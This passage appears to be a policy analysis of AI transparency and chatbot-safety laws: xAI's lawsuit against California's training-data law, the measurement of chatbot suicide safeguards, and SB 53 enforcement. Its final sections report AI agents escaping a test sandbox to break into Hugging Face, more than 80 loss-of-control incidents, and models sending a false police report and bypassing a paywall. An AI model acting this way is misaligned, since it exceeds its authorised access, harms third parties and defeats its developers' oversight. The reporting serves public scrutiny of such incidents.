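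xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. A day later it posted its own summary as a precaution. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

xAI's argument about trade secrets starts from the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. Under California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI says its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods all qualify. It argues that if it disclosed them, rivals would rush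 to obtain any source they lacked. Once everyone knew a secret, xAI would lose that property, and California offers no compensation for the loss.

The argument is strongest for sources that aren't public. If xAI had bought a little-known archive of engineering manuals, naming the seller could send every rival to the same seller. The argument is much weaker for a statement that xAI used web pages, since every large developer does. And if a summary can be as vague as OpenAI's, xAI has little to lose by publishing one. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing, which Mondaq counts against xAI. But this doesn't show that a detailed summary would be harmless, and no court has yet ruled on how much detail the law requires.

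Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI hadn't shown its own were. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap and hadn't claimed that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can still try to provide specifics later in the case.

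xAI also objects that the law reaches back to 2022. It began building models in early 2023, before the legislature had introduced the bill, and says it expected its secrets to stay protected. This is a fair complaint about its first models, but their data is also the least useful to rivals now. xAI released Grok-4 in July 2025, ten months after Newsom signed the law, so it can hardly say the same about that model. In the *Monsanto* case, the Supreme Court found that disclosure could amount to a taking only for data the company had submitted while the government was promising to keep it confidential.

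xAI also argued that the law was too vague because the company couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. Judge Bernal thought the list of 12 topics probably made the duty clear enough. He also pointed out that xAI easily used the word "dataset" in its own complaint, though it had called the word unclear.

### When the state can make a company speak

xAI's other main argument is about free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them, and this covers companies and statements of fact. Much depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

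| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, though courts disagree about how widely | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws survive |

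xAI wants strict scrutiny. It says the state is dictating the content of its speech, and is favouring some viewpoints by exempting models for security, aircraft and defence. It also quotes a legislative analysis of the bill that mentions data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", as evidence that California wants to influence what models say. Even under an easier test, xAI argues, the law should fail, because customers care about how well a model performs and only competitors could use details of its data. It offers its model cards as a better source of information for customers. That would be more persuasive from a company that published more in them. xAI scored only 14 out of 100 on the 2025 Transparency Index.

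California replies that the summaries give facts about a product that help people choose between AI systems. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called this "classic commercial speech" in a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also says that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

Judge Bernal largely agreed that this was commercial speech. He noted that the words about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law suggested an attempt to control models' answers. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the data. For example, someone might want to check whether a model was trained on certain medical information. A summary that puts everything into a few broad groups wouldn't tell that person much.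 If California accepts vague summaries, it weakens its claim that they help consumers, but demanding more detail strengthens xAI's claim about trade secrets.

The state has won at this early stage, but the judge chose intermediate scrutiny and said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under it once both sides had produced more evidence.

Several outside groups have filed briefs on California's side. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a relaxed test when a law gives people accurate information about commercial products. AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material or an overlap with the tests that companies use to measure a model's abilities, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026),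 in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to a list of ingredients on food. They also note that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images only because they could look inside the dataset. That example supports giving investigators access to the data itself, since a developer that doesn't know about such material won't mention it in a summary.

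The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld other disclosure laws. But according to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest also asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force.

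### Facts are easier to require than judgments

Nine days before the hearing, the same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. By two votes to one, it let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or how climate change might affect their finances, probably violated the First Amendment. The financial reporting requirement called for "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments", in the words of National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

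Earlier rulings support the same conclusion. In 2024 the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement for online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts about products and how companies develop them, and to avoid requiring companies to adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

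Disclosing facts about training data looks much like disclosing a company's own emissions. Publishing a summary of catastrophic risk, as SB 53 requires of large developers, looks more like publishing a climate forecast, because it involves a judgment about events that may never happen. This part of SB 53 may therefore be harder to defend than AB 2013, though California could answer that the developer sets its own thresholds and describes its own product. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the laws in New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on one of the briefs for California, expects the courts to lean towards the state.

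Of the explanations a law could require from a company about its model, courts should find it easiest to uphold a requirement to disclose facts about how the company made it. Test results are also facts, though a company could object if the state chose a test the company considered misleading. Requiring a company to list results it can't explain is legally safer than requiring a general forecast of danger, because the list reports what the company has seen.

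Some legal objections might be weaker if companies sent sensitive material to a regulator instead of publishing it. Judge Bernal distinguished AB 2013, which requires companies to address the public directly, from laws that only require them to report to the government. PPC Land explains that the stricter standard applies by default to the first kind. The social media law also required companies to submit their reports to the state, so reporting to the state doesn't automatically make a law safe from challenge. But a confidential report would keep a trade secret intact, so xAI's property argument would be much weaker.

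## Whether safeguards for users' wellbeing can be documented and checked

Trade secrecy is a poor reason for a company not to disclose how its chatbot answers suicidal users, since the information would help rivals very little. Measurement is a bigger obstacle, because few conversations involve someone in danger, software has to find them among millions of others, and experts don't always agree on what the chatbot should have said. Much of what the public knows comes from one company's estimates, published while families were suing and regulators were asking questions.

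### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder applied these shares to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of heightened emotional attachment, with some people in more than one group.

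To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used a system that flags conversations. It warned that small differences in method can change the results a lot because such conversations are so rare. It also has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

OpenAI didn't publish its error rates, so readers can't tell whether its estimate of the share of users at risk is too high or too low. For example, with invented numbers, if 0.1% of users are at risk, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else would flag about 0.15% of users. A system that catches only 40% of at-risk users and has no false alarms would also flag 0.15% if the true share were 0.375%.

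The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, and some of them may find a chatbot helpful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) mentions a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. That figure is weak evidence of a benefit, because it relies on what users believed had helped them.

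### How well the chatbot answered

OpenAI published the estimates together with results for an updated version of GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Subject | Fall in unwanted responses in real use | Automated test score, before and after the update | Fall in unwanted responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
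|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 27%, an embarrassing score for a model that millions of people had been using. But it published that score in the same announcement as the 92%, so readers learned about the weakness when OpenAI could say it had mostly fixed it.

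The figures for real use show how much the rate of bad responses fell, but not what it was before. A 65% fall could take the rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If 1.2 million people a week each had one conversation about suicide, that would leave 84,000 bad responses a week in the first case and 8,400 in the second. The test scores can't be used to work out the earlier rate, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong.

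It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a bad response. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. Because they often disagreed, a score such as 91% is less exact than it looks.

OpenAI wrote the definitions, chose the test conversations and recruited the clinicians, and outsiders had no way to check the 65% figure. This doesn't make the results wrong, and it is mildly reassuring that clinicians and automated tests both found an improvement.

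### What the lawsuits have brought out

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. Soon afterwards, according to AFP's *US regulator probes AI chatbots over child safety concerns* (2025), OpenAI said it had noticed that ChatGPT no longer consistently suggested a mental health service when users mentioned suicidal thoughts in long exchanges. A test that used only short conversations would miss this flaw.

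Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's later plan to route conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply safety rules more consistently. In October, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. The company may already have been working on all this, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least affected when it announced it.

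Courts can also make a company hand over internal records, but the public usually sees them only if someone files them publicly or uses them at trial, and the case may settle before that happens.

In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.ai companion chatbot, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that free-speech law protects a chatbot's output. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and similar ones in other states. The companies promised new safety features for users under 18 but didn't announce what, if anything, they would pay. A family has every right to prefer a settlement to years in court, but it means the public doesn't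 get a jury's judgment of what the companies knew.

Many more cases are pending. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports seven suits filed against OpenAI in California in early November 2025 and another over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida's attorney general had sued in June, and eight more states sued separately on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and reinforced delusions, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. No court has established these claims. A company spokesperson, quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), pointed to OpenAI's protections for different age groups and said that no system is perfect.

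The state cases may reveal more than the private ones. To show that OpenAI misled consumers, the states will want to compare what it told the public with what its own tests found. A state can also insist on a court order changing the product, whereas a grieving family might settle. But suits like these give companies another reason to say little about safety, although the states also accuse OpenAI of not adequately disclosing risks.

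### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer questions even when it isn't trying to prove that anyone broke the law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm before and after launch, protect children, enforce age limits, and make money from users' engagement.

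As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published a report from this study. The agency often takes years to collect the answers, write a report and approve it for publication, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It may now know a good deal about these companies' safeguards, but customers can't use that information to choose a chatbot.

In January 2026, six days after the settlement order, a member of the law firm that represented Garcia asked the FTC for its internal records on AI harm to children, including staff assessments of the risk. Law Street Media reads the request as groundwork for future cases, in which such records could help show that companies had warning of the danger. Freedom of information law exempts confidential commercial information, so the companies' own answers may stay private.

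A separate FTC investigation could lead to enforcement. The agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violations. News coverage connects the investigation mainly with AI agents that exceeded their instructions, so the investigation may add little about users in distress.

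### What California's chatbot law requires

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk. A separate California law, SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, deals with distressed users. SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes some other bots, such as those used only for customer service. It is harder to tell whether it covers general-purpose chatbots, because people use the same product for office work and for talking about personal problems.

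The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, the operator must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report with the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of its protocols. The office will post data from the reports online.

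Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The threat of lawsuits could worry a company more than a regulator with a small staff would. It also gives the published protocol some force, because a family can cite it when asking the company why their child never saw a referral.

Earlier drafts would have required operators to disclose much more to the public. The version that the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) analysed in July 2025 required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users' conversations and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. It also required regular independent audits of compliance and had operators publish summaries of them. The legislature cut all these requirements in the following weeks. According to Built In, it also dropped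 a requirement to report how often minors' suicidal thoughts led to a suicide or an attempt, which operators would have struggled to find out. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

The reports on detected suicidal thoughts were removed from the bill so late that some of its supporters were still praising them. In September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) quoted the state's psychiatrists, who thought the reports particularly important, although the bill it described no longer included them.

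Two objections probably contributed to the cuts. A coalition led by the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce called the reporting and audit requirements too onerous. The Assembly committee also worried about free speech, because of the 2024 ruling against California's social media reporting law. Counting suicidal conversations raises a similar problem because the company has to classify what users say. A count of referrals records only what the company did, which may be why that requirement remained.

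The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require them to report what they measure.

### Why a count of referrals misleads

Three hypothetical chatbot services each handle 10 million conversations, 10,000 of which involve a person at risk. Each chatbot refers the user to a crisis line whenever its detector flags a conversation.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
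|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people at risk that it catches | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of other conversations that it wrongly flags | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Correct referrals | 9,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Mistaken referrals | 99,900 | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total referrals | About 109,000 | About 104,000 | About 5,000 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

California's report would contain only the total. A and B have almost the same total, although B misses six times as many people. B's total is about 20 times C's, but both catch the same number of people, and the difference is due to B's false alarms. Readers who took a high total as a sign of good protection would therefore rank B far above C, and those who took it as a sign of a dangerous product would wrongly prefer C to A.

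False alarms also do some harm. In service B, 96% of the people who see the crisis message don't need it, and users who see it whenever they complain about work may learn to ignore it. In service C, only 20% of referrals are mistaken. Which service is better depends on how much harm a needless message does compared with missing someone in danger. Most people would accept many needless messages to reach one person in danger, but at some ratios the better choice isn't obvious.

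Real reports will be harder still to compare, because the services will differ in size and in who uses them. The law limits the report to the listed items, so an operator can't use it to give the number of conversations behind its count. One person might also receive ten referrals in a long conversation. A chatbot that shows a helpline number and then keeps encouraging a delusion would still add to the total.

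### The audits return for children

A year after cutting the audits from SB 243, the legislature brought back a version of them for users under 18 in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators, from July 2027, to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each kind of harm and explain the methods. An operator that uses only public tests must justify not running others. Operators must also publish a child safety policy describing their protections.

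The first independent audits are due by January 2029, or before a chatbot's launch if that is later, and then every two years. Auditors must describe what the operator did about each risk and how it tested whether the measures worked. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) notes that operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, so a small company could go years without one even if its only business is providing companionship to lonely teenagers.

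The public will see a high-level summary that the operator posts. The state's attorney general gets a longer summary, can ask for the full report only for cause, and must keep it confidential. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required yearly audits, sent every full report to the attorney general, and let qualified researchers study the reports in confidence. The loss of researchers' access matters most because they could have compared methods across companies without revealing any company's secrets to a rival.

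Adam's Law doesn't help adults, and it doesn't change SB 243's referral count. It also depends on knowing who is a child. OpenAI places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. The teen version can't protect a 15-year-old the system misclassifies as an adult, so the error rate of the age estimate matters as much as any test of the chatbot's answers.

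### What a useful report would contain

OpenAI's 2025 announcement and the SB 243 report both omit several numbers that readers would need to compare services.

| Information | OpenAI, October 2025 | SB 243 report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who appear to be at risk | Yes | No |
| Share of people at risk that the system catches | No | No |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | No | No |
| How often the chatbot answers badly in real use | Only the improvement | No |
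| How often the chatbot raises suicide first | No | Cut from the bill |
| Number of crisis referrals | No | Yes |
| Check by someone independent | No | Cut from the bill |

It would also give separate results for long conversations, for minors and for each version of the product. Claude's self-harm scores depended heavily on the system prompt, so a single figure for a model isn't enough. When a company changes its definitions, it should apply the old and new ones to the same month of conversations, so that readers can see how much of any change in the results comes from the new definitions. OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with the 2025 ones.

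The share of people at risk whom a system misses is the hardest number to get, because the system didn't flag them. In service B, about one unflagged conversation in 1,650 involves a person at risk, so clinicians would have to read about 16,500 of them to find ten such cases. In service A, they would have to read almost 100,000.

Scripted conversations are a cheaper way to estimate the share of at-risk conversations a system catches. Clinicians could write 500 conversations in which a person is at risk, some of them long and indirect, and an evaluator could run them through the live product. If the system caught 90%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish A from B. The evaluator would have to keep the scripts secret and replace them regularly, or companies could train on them. Invented users may also express themselves more clearly than real ones,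 which a small sample of real conversations would help to check.

### Privacy, gaming and the lack of agreed measures

Privacy is the most serious objection to these measures. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health to detect suicidal thoughts. Someone who knows that a company might read a conversation, or tell a parent about it, may decide not to mention the thoughts to anyone. Adam's Law requires operators to keep certain records of a child's conversations for at least three years, which adds to the information they store but could also help a family find out what happened.

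The privacy objection applies more to detecting suicidal thoughts than to publishing figures about them. Under SB 243, operators are already expected to respond when a user expresses such thoughts, so they have to look for them whether or not they publish any results, and a published percentage doesn't identify anyone. Asking clinicians to read real conversations intrudes further, which is a reason to rely mainly on scripted conversations and to ask users for permission to read real ones.

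Companies could also manipulate the numbers. They could report fewer people at risk by counting only those who describe a definite plan, and fewer bad responses by having the chatbot end every conversation that mentions suicide. Some of the families suing OpenAI have demanded that it end chats about self-harm. This might have saved some people, but others would lose the only thing they were willing to talk to late at night. A fair measure would have to count an abrupt ending as a possible failure, and someone would have to judge when it was one.

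Clinicians can disagree about judgments like that, as OpenAI's did. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, SB 243 doesn't define suicidal ideation or explain which methods count as evidence-based, so two careful operators could measure different things and both comply. The Office of Suicide Prevention could reduce this problem by publishing a common set of example conversations, each rated by several clinicians. Companies could then report how their systems did on the examples nearly all the clinicians agreed on, and separately on the disputed ones. Separate results would make failures in the clear cases visible, though they wouldn't settle what a chatbot should say in the disputed ones.

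No report of this kind would show whether safeguards save lives, because a company rarely learns what happens to users after they close the app. It could, however, test which of two crisis messages leads more people to contact a helpline, and publish the result. Competitors would copy the better message, which would be good for their users.

### Who does the work, and with what money

Companies have published far less about the effort behind these safeguards than about the results. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians had supported its research in the preceding months by writing model answers, rating responses or giving advice. That count doesn't show how much work each clinician did. OpenAI didn't say in that announcement how many of its own employees worked on the problem or what it spent. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety's share of research computation covers safety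 research in general, and computation is probably a small part of protecting a suicidal user.

The laws barely cover the staff and budgets behind these safeguards. SB 243's yearly report includes neither. Under Adam's Law, auditors must assess whether the operator has put senior people in charge of its child safety controls and given them real authority, and the operator's public summary may mention the auditors' findings. But the first audits may not come until 2029.

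Companies could easily inflate a total count of safety staff. If a company had 500 safety staff, with 450 working on spam and fraud and only 20 helping users in distress, its total could look much better than that of a company with 60 people who all work on distress. Useful figures would separate these jobs, count part-time advisers by the hours they work, and cover several consecutive years so that readers could see cuts. Even these figures would not measure how well a company protects users, because a large team can do poor work and good software can replace some reviewers.

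Readers can still use staff numbers to test a company's other claims, such as what it says about human review. If reviewers at service A spent five minutes on each of its 109,000 flagged conversations, they would need about 9,000 hours, or between four and five people working full time for a year. A service with a billion conversations and the same detector would need about 450 reviewers. If it employed 20, they could have read at most about 4% of the flagged conversations at that pace.

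## Whether disclosure laws change what companies do

Governments have required other industries to disclose information for decades, and researchers who measured the effects found mixed results. Officials have been able to enforce frontier AI laws for less than a year, and the evidence about those laws consists mostly of accusations, one state lawsuit and unfinished inquiries.

### Restaurant grades and surgeons' death rates

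In January 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants for hygiene and giving them letter-grade cards to display. An A meant a score of at least 90 out of 100. Inspectors had long scored kitchens, but few diners saw the scores. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Some cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times and others left them voluntary, so Jin and Leslie could compare cities that had the rule with cities that didn't. Inspection scores rose. Restaurants with an A took in about 6% more than before, while those with a C took in about 1% less. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

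The restaurant grade cards became a standard example of a disclosure rule that works. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader published a reanalysis with better data on illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness in the earlier years was unusually high. The same method showed a similar fall in illness in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading. Some of the rise in scores is also suspect, because many restaurants landed just above 90, as they would if inspectors were reluctant to give an 89. The cards probably changed how restaurants and inspectors behaved, but there is no longer good evidence that they made diners healthier.

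Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations. A surgeon can lower that rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. After the rates were published, surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, spending rose, and sicker patients did worse. The states had adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but doctors knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed. If people judge an AI developer on published test results, it can similarly avoid the tests its model is likely to do badly on, since it usually knows which ones those are.

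### Who would use the information

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared a range of disclosure policies, from financial reporting to nutrition labels. The policies that worked best put the information where people already made their decisions. They concluded that disclosure works only if users notice the information and change what they do because of it, and the company notices that change and finds it worthwhile to improve. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, looks weak at most of these steps.

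| Step | Restaurant grade | Published report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| People see it when they decide | On display at the restaurant | In a document on the developer's website |
| They understand it | One letter | Often takes an expert |
| They can act on it | Eat somewhere else | Customers can switch, but other people a model might harm can't |
| The company notices and responds | Sales fall within weeks | Mostly through the press, large customers or officials |

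Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandatory disclosure routinely fails because people don't read it, can't interpret it and get far too much of it. They say lawmakers keep choosing it because it looks cheap and offends few people, but it can take the place of rules that would do more good.

They mainly criticize disclosure meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions, such as the small print on a mortgage. A training data summary written for every chatbot user fits that description well, but SB 53 fits it less well. Almost nobody will read a safety framework before using a chatbot, but a watchdog group can read it and complain to the attorney general. The law's effect then depends on whether the group can tell that a company broke its promise, and whether the state acts.

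### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the release would break the law if the allegation is true.

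OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it didn't think the model had. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

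OpenAI wrote the rule, found it ambiguous and interpreted it in its own favour on the day it released the model that raised the question, though it may be right about what it meant. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. SB 53 has no similar rule for frameworks, so a company benefits from writing its framework vaguely.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced any action on the complaint, so nobody outside the office knows whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, is still looking into the complaint or never took it up.

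The Midas Project accused OpenAI again in September. In May the company had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. Under that framework, OpenAI assesses each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and gives it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

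OpenAI could have assigned the tiers without publishing them. Still, this complaint is easier to judge than the one in February, because anyone can check whether a system card includes a risk tier. The February complaint, about GPT-5.3-Codex, depends on an ability that OpenAI itself can't measure directly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it with its own testing. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the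 company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, because the break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable without an injury, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. KQED takes that exclusion to cover what OpenAI was doing, though this is a little unclear because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

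Other laws leave the same gap. According to an explainer CNA published in September, all 50 states have laws on notifying people whose personal data is exposed in a breach. Those laws mainly put the duty on the company that suffered the breach. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour doesn't cause a data breach, harm consumers or affect investors. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public might not have heard of it.

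A duty to report wouldn't have solved every problem. The state would have received a confidential report up to 15 days after OpenAI discovered what had happened, while the public knew within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. A company also can't report something it hasn't noticed, so a duty to watch models closely enough during tests to detect incidents might be more useful here.

### What should count as an incident

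OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* warns against reading them as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number came out because the state was investigating. If nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few or none of them.

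A definition based on harm excludes the near misses that would be most useful for preventing harm. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 in which American pilots and controllers report close calls. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The system works partly because NASA isn't the agency that punishes pilots.

A definition that doesn't require harm could cover a great many events. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, and their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists some of the events that came to light after July. One model tried to hack a university's digital library, one sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and one got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The groups cite reports that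 companies were investigating thousands of events in which models acted without human intervention.

Thousands of reports a year might be manageable. At two hours each, 3,000 reports would take 6,000 hours, or about three officials working full time. Inconsistent reporting is a larger problem. If one company reported every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file and another reported only successful break-ins, the more careful company would look worse. A rule could require a full report within days whenever a model gets into an outsider's system without permission, and a quarterly count of everything else. Getting past a paywall would then require a full report, which seems excessive, but the requirement would at least be clear to everyone.

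Ziosi and colleagues also want California to receive fuller information on serious incidents. They consider how those reports are sorted to be one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

### The state turns to older laws

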